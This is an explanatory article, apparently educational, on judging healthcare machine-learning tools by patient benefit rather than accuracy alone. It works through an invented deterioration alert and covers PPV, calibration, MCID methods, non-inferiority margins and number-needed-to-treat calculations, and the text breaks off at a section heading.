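# From accuracy to patient benefit: how to judge machine-learning tools in healthcare

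## What an accuracy score measures and what it leaves out

Machine-learning tools in healthcare are computer programs that find patterns in the records of past patients and apply those patterns to new patients. Some read scans or tissue slides and suggest a diagnosis. Others estimate the chance of a future event, such as a collapse on a hospital ward, or propose a drug dose. Large language models, which generate text, now draft notes and answer clinical questions.

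Developers usually test a machine-learning tool by running it on past cases with known answers and scoring how well its output matches them. The score matters because a tool that cannot distinguish sick patients from healthy ones is of little use. But the test cannot change what happened to the patients in the dataset. For a new patient to benefit, a clinician has to see the output, believe it and act differently because of it, and that action has to help. An accuracy score measures the output but none of these later steps.

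### An invented hospital alert

This section and later ones use an invented hospital alert as an example, with round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy. The tool uses the vital signs and blood results of everyone on the wards to estimate each patient's risk of deteriorating, which here means dying on the ward or needing intensive care. It alerts staff when a patient's risk passes a set threshold. It covers 10,000 admissions, of whom 400, or 4%, will deteriorate.

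| | Will deteriorate | Will not deteriorate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 | 960 | 1,260 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 8,640 | 8,740 |
| Total | 400 | 9,600 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the tool flags, here 300 of 400, or 75%. Specificity is the share of people without it whom the tool leaves unflagged, here 8,640 of 9,600, or 90%. Both measures group patients by outcome, which a nurse looking at a flag doesn't yet know. The nurse needs the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged patients who have, or will have, the condition. Here it is 300 of 1,260, about 24%, so roughly three flags in four are false alarms. PPV depends on how common the condition is. If only 1% of the 10,000 admissions deteriorated, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce 75 true flags and 990 false ones, a PPV of 7%.

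Accuracy, in the narrow sense, is the share of all patients whom the tool classifies correctly. The alert gets 8,940 of 10,000 right, or 89.4%. A tool that flagged nobody would get 9,600 right, or 96%. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) make the general point that the further an event's frequency is from one half, the easier it is to beat a real model on accuracy by putting everyone in the larger group.

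The invented figures are close to real ones. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six deterioration scores on 362,926 hospital stays in the Yale New Haven system. Of these stays, 4.6% included a death on the ward or a transfer from the ward to intensive care. A machine-learning model named eCART performed best. At its high-risk setting, it flagged 12.9% of stays and caught 76.1% of the deteriorations, giving a PPV of about 27% per stay.

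Moving the threshold changes all of these numbers but not the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which summarises performance across every threshold. The AUC is the probability that the tool ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1; eCART's was 0.895. Because the AUC depends only on ranking, it can be high even when the predicted risks are badly wrong. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. If all its probabilities were divided by 100, its AUC would not change, but surgeons following the model would deny extensive surgery to women who almost certainly have cancer.

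An accuracy score leaves out calibration, which is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated tool assigns 100 patients a 20% risk, about 20 of them will have the event. In the validation data that Van Calster and colleagues used, ADNEX had an excellent AUC of 0.91, but there were 23% more malignant tumours than its probabilities implied. A model can also be well calibrated and have a poor AUC. Calibration in particular often worsens when a tool is used in a new hospital.

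None of this justifies using a tool. Van Calster and colleagues argue that no AUC value shows that a model is useful, and that good discrimination (the ability to rank) plus good calibration is not enough to conclude that a model can guide decisions about surgery.

### From output to patient

This problem arose with ordinary diagnostic tests well before machine learning. *Assessing the value of diagnostic tests* (Ferrante di Ruffano, Hyde and colleagues, 2012) describes a sequence in which someone performs the test, and a doctor weighs the result with other evidence, makes a diagnosis, chooses a treatment and carries it out. Sometimes this sequence leads to a better outcome for the patient. In one trial of patients with early bladder cancer, a fluorescent light source let doctors find and treat more lesions at the first examination, and fewer cancers came back.

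An accurate test may also fail to help patients if doctors are unwilling to act on its result alone. In one trial, patients with lung cancer who were awaiting surgery had PET scans, which identified people whose disease had spread too far for an operation to help. Surgeons still preferred to confirm the finding with their usual operative staging, and the proportion of patients who avoided having their chest opened did not change. A rapid genetic test for telling viral from bacterial chest infections also failed to speed up treatment, because doctors would not rely on it alone and waited for the slower bacterial results.

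Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues add that patients can benefit from a test that is no more accurate. For patients with pneumonia acquired on a ventilator, a faster test of which antibiotics would work gave results 2.8 days earlier on average, and the patients who had it spent fewer days with a fever and fewer days on the ventilator.

Sensitivity does not measure how early a warning comes. In the comparison by Edelson and colleagues, eCART and the National Early Warning Score, which staff can add up without a computer, caught almost the same share of deteriorations at their moderate-risk settings (83.8% and 84.2%). The median warning time was 22 hours for eCART and 31 hours for the simpler score, although the simpler score flagged far more patients to achieve this. Whether the extra nine hours would help patients depends on what staff could do with them, which a retrospective comparison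 of scores cannot show.

A correct flag may also add nothing to what staff already know. Ehrmann, Joshi and colleagues (2023) argue in *Making machine learning matter to clinicians* that the usual measures do not reflect what a model adds to a clinician's own judgement. An experienced nurse may already be worried about most of the 300 patients whom the invented alert flags correctly, and others may be dying of something no treatment will reverse. The alert can help only those patients whom staff would have missed or reached too late, and for whom a treatment exists that works better when it starts early. The 75% does not show how many such patients there are.

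A model can predict accurately and still harm patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer people because of its side effects. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing, and it treats only the patients with the longest expected survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre now treats the people who gain least and withholds treatment from those who would have gained most. The untreated patients die sooner, as the model predicted. The gap in survival between the two groups widens, so the model's AUC after launch is as good as before, or better.

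An alert's measured positive predictive value (PPV) can also drop because the alert works. If staff act on it and prevent a patient's deterioration, that patient is recorded as a false alarm. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a related result for a simplified setting in which doctors previously treated everybody or nobody and the model adds one new yes-or-no characteristic. If the model is well calibrated both before launch and while it guides treatment, it has made no difference to outcomes. A hospital that tracks only accuracy after launch could therefore withdraw a tool that helps patients or keep one that harms them.

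### Four kinds of outcome

If accuracy is not enough, a study has to measure something closer to patient benefit. The standard framework for what to measure comes from radiology. Fryback and Thornbury (1991), in *The efficacy of diagnostic imaging*, arranged studies of imaging in six levels and argued that success at each level is necessary but never sufficient for success at the next. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, use a version adapted to software, and the table applies that version to the invented alert.

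| Level | What a study measures | For the invented alert | Kind of outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical | Whether the software runs and gives repeatable output | Risk scores appear on time and without errors | Technical |
| 2. Diagnostic accuracy | Sensitivity, specificity, AUC | 75% and 90% at the chosen threshold | Technical |
| 3. Diagnostic thinking | Change in the clinician's judgement | Nurses become worried about patients they had thought stable | Process |
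| 4. Therapeutic | Change in treatment or further tests | Doctors arrive sooner and start treatment earlier | Process |
| 5. Patient outcome | Quality of life, illness, survival | Fewer patients die | Patient |
| 6. Societal | Costs set against health gained | Cost per year of healthy life | Economic |

Technical outcomes describe the tool, process outcomes describe what clinicians think and do, and patient outcomes describe how people feel, how well they function and whether they survive.

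The table has no row for surrogate outcomes. A surrogate is a measurement, such as a blood value or an error count, that stands in for what happens to the patient. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a checklist for people writing up trials, stresses that a surrogate does not measure the benefit itself. For the alert, a fall in blood lactate, which rises when tissues are short of oxygen, would be a surrogate for survival. Researchers like surrogates because they change sooner and more often than death rates.

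A process outcome becomes a surrogate when someone uses it as evidence of better health. Staub, Lord and colleagues (2012), in *Using patient management as a surrogate for patient health outcomes*, identify two assumptions behind that step: that the new test is more accurate, and that the resulting changes in treatment help patients. The second assumption is usually the weaker one. For example, MRI finds spots of breast cancer that conventional imaging misses, and some of the women then have more extensive surgery, which is a clear change at level 4. When Staub and colleagues wrote, it was uncertain whether the more extensive surgery helped these women, and women with false positive scans faced extra biopsies and sometimes an unnecessary mastectomy.

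For outcomes at level 5, the basic measure of success is the absolute risk reduction (ARR), which is the event rate without the tool minus the event rate with it. If 5% of patients die without the tool and 4% die with it, the ARR is one percentage point. The number needed to treat (NNT) is 1 divided by the ARR. It is the number of patients who must receive the intervention for one more to benefit over a stated time, which is 100 in this example. The NNT is an estimate, and its margin of error can be wide.

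The same division works on any pair of percentages, so it matters what the percentages count. In September 2026, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reported that AI assistance raised the share of consultations with a correct diagnosis from 62.3% to 74.6%, after statistical adjustment. The difference of 12.3 points gives an "NNT-equivalent" of 8.1, or one more correct diagnosis for about every eight consultations. This is a level 3 result, even though the calculation is the one used for level 5 results. The consultations were simulated, so the study could not measure any benefit to patients' health.

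### The "AI chasm"

By the late 2010s, the gap between good scores and useful tools was being called the "AI Chasm". Keane and Topol (2018), in *With an eye to AI and autonomous diagnosis*, used the term for the gap between a scientifically sound algorithm and any meaningful use of it in the real world. Much of that gap was practical. An algorithm that works on one small dataset also has to work on other populations and scanners, and a company has to rewrite experimental code from scratch before a regulator will accept it as a medical device.

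A year later, in *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence*, Kelly, Karthikesalingam and colleagues (2019), who worked at Google Health and DeepMind, used the phrase more narrowly to mean that accuracy does not necessarily represent clinical efficacy. They wrote that none of the usual measures captures what matters most to patients, which is whether using the model improves their care. As a caution, they cited a randomised trial of software that interpreted babies' heart traces during labour, which found no improvement in outcomes for mothers or babies.

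The distinction between the two meanings matters in practice, because a tool can be widely used without benefiting patients. Keane and Topol give the example of computer-aided detection for mammograms, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in 1998. It was a commercial success, and by 2008 radiologists were using it on 74% of screening mammograms in Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people. Nearly twenty years after approval, a large study concluded that it did not improve the accuracy of mammography and might lead to missed cancers.

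When Kelly and colleagues wrote, there were few enough randomised trials of medical AI to list in a paragraph. There are many more now, but they remain a small part of the literature. Antonissen and colleagues looked for peer-reviewed evidence on 173 radiology products certified for sale in Europe as of March 2023, and found none for 34% of them. Of the 421 papers new since a similar count in 2020, 57% measured diagnostic accuracy and about 24% reached any of levels 3 to 6, nearly the same share as in the earlier count. Even that 24% overstates how many papers showed patient benefit, because a comparison of radiologists' readings with and without the software qualifies as level 3. Randomised trials are especially scarce among studies of language models. *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging*, a review from August 2026, cites a tally of 1,048 such studies in real clinical settings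 between January 2022 and September 2025, of which 19 were prospective randomised trials.

Regulators' requirements are part of the explanation. *Beyond Accuracy*, a 2025 review of tests for infectious diseases, notes that the trials companies run for FDA submissions mostly produce evidence at levels 1 and 2. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary from October 2026, goes further. It treats the whole gap as a governance problem and argues that better models will not close it while regulators, journals and funders reward accuracy on curated datasets. That seems right about why the trials are scarce, but it explains less about why a tool might fail in one. In the lung cancer trial, for example, the scans found what they should have, but the surgeons still preferred to operate.

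## Deciding in advance how large a benefit must be

A trial that measures patient outcomes estimates a difference, such as a pain score two points lower or a death rate half a percentage point lower. Statistical tests show whether chance could easily explain that difference, but not whether it is worth having. Even a trivial difference can be statistically significant if the trial is big enough. Someone has to decide how large the benefit must be, preferably before the results arrive, because people who have seen a result tend to find reasons why it is enough.

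### The smallest change that matters to patients

Many treatments aim to relieve pain, breathlessness or fatigue, which researchers measure with questionnaires. A two-point drop in score means little to anyone who doesn't know the scale. To help interpret such scores, Jaeschke, Singer and Guyatt (1989) proposed the minimal clinically important difference (MCID) in *Measurement of health status*. The MCID is the smallest difference that patients perceive as beneficial and that would justify changing their care, as long as the side effects and cost were tolerable.

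Three studies of people with chronic heart and lung disease estimated the minimal clinically important difference (MCID) by comparing changes in patients' scores with the patients' own overall ratings of how much they had changed. The scores covered breathlessness, fatigue and emotional function. The MCID was about 0.5 points per question, with seven possible answers to each question, or 2.5 points in total on a five-question scale.

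### Three methods and why they disagree

The Roland-Morris Disability Questionnaire (RMDQ) lists 24 ways back pain can limit a person's day. Scores run from 0 to 24, and a higher score means more disability. Suppose 200 patients fill it in before treatment and again three months later, and researchers want to know its minimal clinically important difference (MCID). The figures in the next three paragraphs are invented.

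An anchor-based method estimates the minimal clinically important difference (MCID) by comparing changes in the score with something easier to interpret, usually the patient's own rating of their change. Researchers ask patients whether they feel worse, the same, a little better or much better. Suppose patients who answer "a little better" have improved by 3 points on average. The MCID is then 3. But if patients who answer "the same" have improved by 1 point on average, some researchers would subtract that and report an MCID of 2.

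A distribution-based method uses only the spread of the scores. If the standard deviation at the start is 5 points, a common rule of thumb sets the threshold at half of that, or 2.5 points. Another version uses the minimal detectable change, which is the smallest change that is unlikely to be measurement error. If a single score has a standard error of 2 points, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 2.8, and a change must exceed 1.96 times that, or 5.5 points.

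In the consensus method, the researchers ask a panel of clinicians and patients how large an improvement would be worth having. The panel's median answer is 4 points. Panels may also choose a percentage improvement, such as 30%, which means 3 points for someone who starts at 10 and 6 points for someone who starts at 20.

The same questionnaire now has MCIDs of 2, 2.5, 3, 4 and 5.5 because the methods measure different things. The anchor reflects what patients notice, the spread reflects how much patients differ or how noisy the questionnaire is, and the panel reflects what its members value. The spread also depends on who joins the study. If researchers admitted only people with severe pain, the standard deviation might fall to 3 and the half-deviation rule would give an MCID of 1.5, even though nobody's idea of a worthwhile improvement had changed. Jayadevappa (2017) compared published estimates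 for 90 questionnaires and found that anchor-based and distribution-based methods produced different estimates.

*DELTA2 guidance on choosing the target difference* (Cook, Julious and colleagues, 2018) tells researchers planning trials not to use the distribution method to decide what difference is important. It favours anchors and the opinions of patients and clinicians. Turner, Schünemann and colleagues reached a similar view in *The minimal detectable change cannot reliably replace the minimal important difference*, after comparing the two quantities on four measures of illness. The smallest change a questionnaire can detect may be much smaller or much larger than the smallest change patients care about.

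Anchors have their own weaknesses. A patient who rates her improvement over three months has to remember how she felt at the start. *Assessing the minimal important difference in symptoms* tested an alternative in which people with chronic lung disease compared themselves with other patients instead of with their own past. An anchor also has to correlate with the score it is used to interpret. *The Meaning and Reliability of Minimal Important Differences (MIDs)*, a review of skin-disease measures scored by clinicians, found that 17 of 29 published estimates were presented without reporting whether the anchor and score were correlated. An MCID is therefore better treated as a range. If a trial's conclusion depends on which value in that range is used, it remains largely unsettled whether the benefit is large enough to matter.

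### One person's change and a group's average

An anchor-based MCID describes a change in one person, but trials usually report the difference between two group averages, so the two numbers are not directly comparable.

Suppose the MCID is 3 points and two treatments each improve the average score by 1 point compared with no treatment. Treatment A gives each of its 100 patients 1 extra point, which none of them would notice. Treatment B gives 25 patients 4 extra points and the other 75 nothing. Anyone who compares the averages with the MCID will reject both treatments, although a quarter of the patients on treatment B gained something they value.

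This comparison is common in published work. Kashoo, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Based Physical Therapy Interventions for Non-Specific Low Back Pain*, pooled three randomised trials and found average benefits of 0.72 points on a 10-point pain scale and 1.03 points on the RMDQ. They called both effects clinically small because the MCIDs are 1 point for pain and 2 to 4 points for the RMDQ. But they also describe the trial of selfBACK, an app that tailors advice on managing back pain, in which 52% of users had a clinically meaningful improvement in disability, against 39% of those receiving usual care. This means that for about every eight people who use the app, one more improves meaningfully than would with usual care, which many health services would consider worthwhile.

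Comparing a group average with a threshold can also suggest more precision than the data support. ReachMD reported on a 2026 trial in which patients with chronic pain who followed a self-directed programme scored 0.98 points better than patients treated by a clinician, on a 10-point scale of how much pain interferes with life. The listed minimal clinically important difference (MCID) was 1 point. Dismissing the programme over 0.02 points would be unreasonable, particularly as the 95% confidence interval, 0.65 to 1.31, includes the MCID.

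The opposite mistake is to compare the MCID with the before-and-after change in the treated group alone. In *Clinical Efficacy of Multimodal Exercise Telerehabilitation Based on AI*, people who exercised with AI guidance improved by 3.17 RMDQ points in four weeks, while people who followed a video improved by 1.88. The 3.17-point change looks important, but after statistical adjustment the AI guidance accounted for only 0.91 points.

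A responder analysis avoids both mistakes. The researchers check whether each person improved by at least the MCID, calculate the percentage in each group who did, and subtract one percentage from the other. Readers can convert this difference into a number needed to treat (NNT).

Counting responders treats someone who improves by 29% when the cutoff is 30% the same as someone who got worse, so the analysis discards information and needs more patients. It can also make a small benefit that every patient gets equally look larger. If ten of the patients on treatment A would have improved by 2 points anyway, the 1 extra point from treatment brings them to the 3-point cutoff and all ten become responders. The NNT is therefore the number of people who must be treated for one more to reach the cutoff, even though the treatment itself may have given that person only part of the 3 points. A careful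 trial report gives both the average difference and the responder rates, with a cutoff that the researchers chose beforehand.

### A worked example: AI-guided therapy for back pain

Cognitive behavioural therapy can teach people to cope with chronic pain, but therapists are scarce. *Patient-Centered Pain Care Using Artificial Intelligence and Mobile Health Tools* (Piette, Krein and colleagues, 2016) cites a survey in which half of US Department of Veterans Affairs facilities had no psychological service for pain. It describes a planned trial of software that would ration therapists' time according to how each patient was doing.

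The trial enrolled 278 patients with chronic back pain. The comparison group was offered ten weekly 45-minute telephone sessions with a therapist. Patients in the AI group answered short automated calls every day on topics including their pain, sleep and step count. Each week the software used their answers to recommend a 45-minute call, a 15-minute call or a recorded message from the therapist. It used reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its choices based on the results of earlier ones.

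The results came out in 2022, and Neuroscience News reprints the abstract. At three months, the main time point, average RMDQ scores were 0.72 points better in the AI group (95% confidence interval from 2.06 better to 0.62 worse). At six months, they were 1.24 points better. Both differences are smaller than the 2 to 4 points that Kashoo and colleagues used as the MCID.

The researchers counted patients as responders if their own scores improved by at least 30%, a cutoff taken from consensus guidelines. At six months, 37% of the AI group had improved that much on the RMDQ, compared with 19% of the comparison group. The difference of 18 percentage points gives an NNT of 5.6, so about six people would need to receive the AI-guided version instead of standard therapy for one more to have a meaningful improvement in disability. For pain intensity, the rates were 29% and 17%, which gives an NNT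 of about nine.

The NNT of six warrants caution. The responder figures come from six months, whereas the main time point was three, and average pain intensity did not differ significantly between the groups. The reported P value of 0.01 implies that the NNT could be anywhere from roughly 3 to 23. It is also unclear how much the software's choices contributed. According to Healio's *For chronic pain, AI-assisted therapy may be just as good* (2022), 82% of the AI group completed all the weekly sessions, against 57% of the comparison group. Short calls and recorded messages are easier to fit into a week, and no group received them on a fixed schedule without the AI, so the trial supports the whole package, including the daily calls, more firmly than it supports the algorithm.

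A larger trial of remote therapy for chronic pain, without AI, defined its main outcome in advance using the MCID. *Telehealth and Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy-Based Treatments for High-Impact Chronic Pain* (2025) randomised 2,331 people and counted how many had at least 30% less pain after three months. That included 32.0% of people with a health coach, 26.6% with an online course and 20.8% with usual care. Compared with usual care, the NNT is about 9 for the coach and 18 for the course. Because the threshold was already set, no one could later choose a cutoff that made the results look better. The results are a fair standard for AI versions to meet.

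### When the outcome is yes or no

Outcomes such as death or a move to intensive care clearly matter to patients, but many people have to bear the burden of an intervention so that a few can avoid them. The smallest worthwhile difference is the smallest absolute risk reduction (ARR) that justifies that burden. Its reciprocal is the threshold number needed to treat (NNT), the largest NNT at which the benefit still outweighs the harms, burden and cost.

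Day (2016), in *Planning clinically relevant biomarker validation studies*, describes earlier work by Sinclair and colleagues, who calculated this threshold from the costs and relative values of the outcomes. A simplified version needs only the frequency of side effects and how bad they are relative to the event the drug prevents. Suppose 5% of people who take a preventive drug get a side effect that patients regard as one-fifth as bad as that event. Treating 100 people then causes five side effects, which together are as bad as one event, so the threshold NNT is 100. The drug does more good than harm if its actual NNT is 40, but more harm than good if it is 250. Including the drug's price or the inconvenience of taking it would lower the threshold.

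The invented hospital has to make the same kind of judgement about its alert. Each alert takes about 40 minutes of nurses' and doctors' time, takes them away from other patients and sometimes leads to unnecessary blood tests. After discussing this with staff and patient representatives, the hospital decides to accept at most 30 alerts, or 20 hours of work, for each deterioration prevented. A hospital with more staff might accept 50. The limit depends on what the hospital values, so it can't be calculated from data alone, but the hospital can write it down before seeing any results.

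The limit determines the smallest worthwhile difference. The tool produces 1,260 alerts per 10,000 admissions, so it must prevent at least 42 of the 400 expected deteriorations. That would reduce the deterioration rate from 4% to 3.58%, an ARR of 0.42 percentage points.

### How much loss to accept

Some tools are attractive because they save time or money, and their users would be content if patients did no worse. Researchers can test this with a non-inferiority trial. They set a margin, the largest loss of benefit they would accept in return for the savings, and the tool passes if the confidence interval rules out a loss that large. MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI-supported breast screening, used a margin of 20%.

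The back pain trial had this design. Its three-month confidence interval extended to a loss of 0.62 RMDQ points, so the AI-guided therapy would have passed with any wider margin. In return, it used 30% of the therapist time that weekly 45-minute sessions would have taken, Healio reported.

A small loss of benefit per patient can be worth accepting if it lets therapists treat more people. In simulations run before the trial, Piette and colleagues estimated that the AI-guided therapy would achieve 93% of the usual improvement in physical activity with 44% of the therapists' time. The same therapists could then treat more than twice as many people, roughly doubling the total improvement. This applies only if patients are waiting for therapy. In a clinic where everyone already gets it, patients would lose 7% of the improvement, and the clinic would gain the therapists' time.

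A margin can also be too wide. If standard therapy beats no therapy by 2 points and the margin is 2 points, a treatment with no effect could qualify as non-inferior. The margin should therefore be well below the known benefit of the standard treatment, and below any loss that patients would mind. As with an MCID, researchers need to fix the margin in advance, because otherwise they could set it just wider than the worst plausible result so that the treatment passes.

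### Choosing the difference a trial looks for

Before recruiting anyone, researchers choose a target difference, the size of effect that their trial should be able to detect reliably. This choice largely determines how many patients they need. For a score such as the RMDQ, halving the target difference quadruples the number of patients, so researchers have an incentive to choose a large target. Cook and colleagues note that many published targets seem to be based on convenience or the research budget.

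Their guidance starts with whether the difference would be important to patients, clinicians or whoever pays for care, and whether it is realistic given earlier evidence. They consider a target that meets both conditions especially suitable for a definitive trial. It can be larger than the smallest important difference if that is plausible or if clinicians would not change their practice for less. Researchers have to justify why the difference matters unless the outcome is death or another serious event.

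Cook and colleagues treat standardised effect sizes as a last resort. A standardised effect size is the difference divided by the standard deviation, and by convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large, whatever outcome is measured. Cook and colleagues also warn against using a pilot trial to set a realistic target, because pilot trials are usually too small to estimate one.

A statistically significant result does not establish that the effect was as large as the target difference, because the usual test is only for whether there is any difference at all. The confidence interval is more informative. If the invented hospital ran a trial and found an ARR of 0.3 percentage points with an interval from 0.1 to 0.5, it could conclude that the alert had a real effect, but not whether the effect reached the required 0.42. If the interval were from 0.1 to 0.35, the hospital could conclude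 that the alert was not worth the staff's time.

### Whether an AUC or a milligram can have an MCID

Developers often want a threshold for quantities they can measure early, such as the area under the curve (AUC) or the average error of a dosing tool. For example, they might want to say that an AUC must rise by 0.02, or that a dose must be within 1 mg, before the improvement matters. This is reasonable because most teams cannot run a trial for every version of a model.

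An MCID is a change that patients value, and patients don't experience an AUC. The value of a given rise in AUC depends on which patients the model ranks more accurately. A deterioration alert might gain 0.02 in AUC by better ranking patients whose risk is far below the alert threshold, and staff would see the same alerts as before. The importance of a dosing error in milligrams likewise depends on the drug and the patient. An error of 2 mg a day is trivial for paracetamol, which adults take by the gram, but serious for warfarin, a blood thinner whose daily dose is often around 5 mg. Even with the same drug, an extra 1 mg is an overdose of 50% for a patient who needs 2 mg and 12.5% for one who needs 8 mg.

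A required level of accuracy can still be defensible if it is derived from the patient outcome. Day's method starts by asking the clinician leading the study to imagine a list of clinic patients, exactly one of whom will benefit if all of them are treated, though nobody knows which one. The length of this list is the number needed to treat (NNT). The clinician decides how short the list must be to comfortably treat everybody, and how long it must be to comfortably treat nobody. Day calls the range between those two numbers the discomfort range, in which either decision feels wrong. A useful test splits patients into a positive group whose NNT is below the range and a negative group whose NNT is above it.

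Each of the two numbers gives a threshold for one predictive value. The positive predictive value (PPV) must exceed 1/(lower number). The negative predictive value (NPV), the share of test-negative patients who don't have the condition, must exceed 1 − 1/(upper number).

Day applied this to early cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, a cancer of the skin that usually progresses slowly but in about 15% of patients advances quickly and kills them. To decide which patients should have aggressive treatment immediately, the lead investigator chose 2 and 30 as the limits. The test therefore needs a PPV of 50% and an NPV of 97%.

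To find the sensitivity and specificity that would produce those values, Day runs Bayes' theorem backwards. Write O for the odds of having the condition before the test, P for PPV/(1 − PPV) and N for NPV/(1 − NPV). Then:

- sensitivity = (N − 1/O) / (N − 1/P)
- specificity = (P − O) / (P − 1/N)

Here O is 0.15/0.85, P is 1 and N is 29, which gives a sensitivity of 83.3% and a specificity of 85.3%. A count of 1,000 people confirms these figures. The test finds 125 of the 150 who have the fast-moving disease and misses 25, and it wrongly flags 125 of the other 850. Half of the 250 positives are therefore correct, and one in 30 of the 750 negatives is a missed case.

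The calculation also helps identify targets that make no sense. One researcher told Day that a PPV of 15% and an NPV of 70% would be good enough. Those figures imply treating everybody on a list of fewer than 6.7 patients and nobody on a list of more than 3.3, so they contradict each other for lists of four to six. Another team's target was a sensitivity of 30% and a specificity of 70%, which could be achieved by flagging 30% of patients at random.

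Even this method does not produce a required AUC, because sensitivity and specificity fix only one point on a tool's ROC curve. A tool that exactly met the lymphoma requirement could have an AUC anywhere from 0.71 to 0.98.

The hardest part is deciding who counts as the one patient who benefits. Day discusses a proposed test to identify women with endometrial cancer who should see a specialist surgeon, because only extensive surgery would reveal how far the disease had spread. Finding more disease would not help a woman whose treatment stayed the same or whose extra treatment had no effect. Day concludes that the one patient must be someone who benefits, not just someone with hidden disease. Such patients are rarer and their number is harder to estimate, but Day prefers a rough estimate of this number to an exact estimate of an irrelevant one.

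The hospital's own limit is 30 alerts for each deterioration prevented. With a PPV of 24%, about one in four alerts correctly flags a patient who will deteriorate. To stay within the limit, staff must prevent deterioration in at least 42 of the 300 correctly flagged patients, or 14%. The minimum PPV that the hospital should demand is 1 divided by the product of 30 and the share of correctly flagged patients whose deterioration the alert allows staff to prevent.

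| Share of correctly flagged patients saved by the alert | PPV needed to stay within 30 alerts |
|---|---|
| 25% | 13% |
| 14% | 24% |
| 10% | 33% |
| 5% | 67% |
| 3% | Impossible |

If staff can save only 5%, the developers would have to remove most of the false alarms without losing any true ones. Below 3.3%, even an alert with no false alarms would exceed the limit, so the hospital would do better to look for a more effective response to deterioration than for a more accurate model.

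## Calculating how many patients must be exposed for one to benefit

The hypothetical hospital will accept at most 30 alerts for each deterioration prevented, so it needs to calculate how many alerts the tool actually produces for each one. For a drug, the equivalent figure is the number needed to treat (NNT), which takes one line of arithmetic. The calculation needs more care for a prediction tool, which assesses thousands of patients and flags some of them but does not itself treat anyone, so "treated" could mean several different groups.

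### The calculation

Laupacis, Sackett and Roberts (1988) introduced the number needed to treat (NNT) in *An Assessment of Clinically Useful Measures of the Consequences of Treatment*. Researchers usually described a treatment's effect in relative terms. In *The number needed to treat*, Cook and Sackett (1995) use trials of blood pressure drugs to show what relative terms leave out. Among patients with moderately raised blood pressure, about 20% of those taking a placebo would have a stroke within five years, against 12% of those taking the drugs. The absolute risk reduction (ARR) is therefore 8 percentage points. The NNT is 1 divided by the ARR, and 1 divided by 0.08 is 12.5. This is rounded up by convention, so a doctor would have to treat 13 such patients for five years to prevent one stroke.

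The relative risk reduction is the ARR divided by the event rate without treatment, here 8 divided by 20, or 40%. In patients with mildly raised blood pressure, the drugs also cut the risk by 40%, but only 1.5% of these patients would have a stroke without treatment, so the ARR is 0.6 percentage points and the NNT is 167. A doctor who knew only the relative risk reduction might treat both groups equally aggressively.

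### What the number depends on

Baseline risk, the event rate without treatment, has the largest effect in that example. Cook and Sackett's shortcut for patients whose risk differs from the trial participants' is to divide the trial's NNT by the ratio of the patient's risk to the participants' risk. With a trial NNT of 12.5, a patient at half the participants' risk has an NNT of 12.5 divided by 0.5, which is 25.

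The shortcut works only if the relative risk reduction is the same at every level of risk. *Assessing and reporting heterogeneity in treatment effects in clinical trials* includes a table that splits one trial by predicted risk. The NNT was 30 overall, 11 for patients with a predicted risk above 15%, and 32 for those between 5% and 15%. Below 5%, slightly more patients had the event with the intervention than without it. This result is too imprecise to show harm, and the data are compatible with the same relative benefit in all three groups. But even if the overall 30% relative reduction applied to the low-risk patients, their NNT would be about 95, roughly three times the overall NNT.

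An NNT also needs a time period. *The Number Needed to Treat* (Suissa, 2015) discusses a pooled analysis of 22 trials of tiotropium, an inhaled drug for chronic lung disease. The analysis reported that treating 16 patients "over one year" would prevent one of them from having a flare-up, although the trials lasted from 3 to 48 months. The NNT was 72 in the three-month trials, 15 in the one-year trials and 250 in the four-year trials. It probably rose at four years because the outcome was having any flare-up at all. Given enough time, most patients have at least one with or without the drug.

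Patients also leave trials at different times, so dividing events by patients gives the wrong answer. The standard remedy is the Kaplan–Meier method, which estimates the share of patients who have had the event by a given time, counting each patient only while they are under observation. In Suissa's hypothetical one-year trial, 60% of patients leave observation early. Of 1,000 patients on placebo, 324 have liver failure, compared with 238 of 1,000 on a drug called Feclad. These simple percentages give an NNT of 12. The Kaplan–Meier estimates at one year are 45.4% and 44.1%, which give an NNT of 77, because Feclad mostly delayed liver failure and many patients had left before the later cases occurred. In a real trial of blood pressure treatment in very elderly people, the published NNT was 94 over two years, and Suissa's correction lowers it to 63.

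If a treatment mainly delays events, counting how many have occurred by a single date summarizes its benefit poorly. *An alternative approach for estimating the number needed to treat* (2019) proposes basing the number on the average survival time gained instead. The calculation for the invented alert has a similar weakness because it only counts deaths during one hospital admission. If the staff's response only postponed some deaths until after discharge, the alert would look more effective than it was.

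The NNT also depends on the comparator. In the trial of remote therapy for chronic pain described earlier, the NNT for a health coach was about 9 compared with usual care and about 19 compared with the online course, for the same patients and outcome. A hospital that already uses a paper early warning score should therefore compare an AI alert with that score, not with having no score. If the alert would prevent 60 deteriorations per 10,000 admissions and the paper score already prevents 40, switching would prevent 20 more, so the NNT is 500 instead of 167.

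Finally, each NNT applies to only one outcome. If 12 of the 60 deteriorations that the alert prevents were deaths, the NNT for preventing a death would be 833 admissions. Suissa cites an analysis of low-dose aspirin in which 67 people had to take it to prevent one death, and 100 to cause one non-fatal bleed in the gut. Weighing those two numbers requires deciding how much worse a death is than a bleed.

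### Intervals that run through infinity

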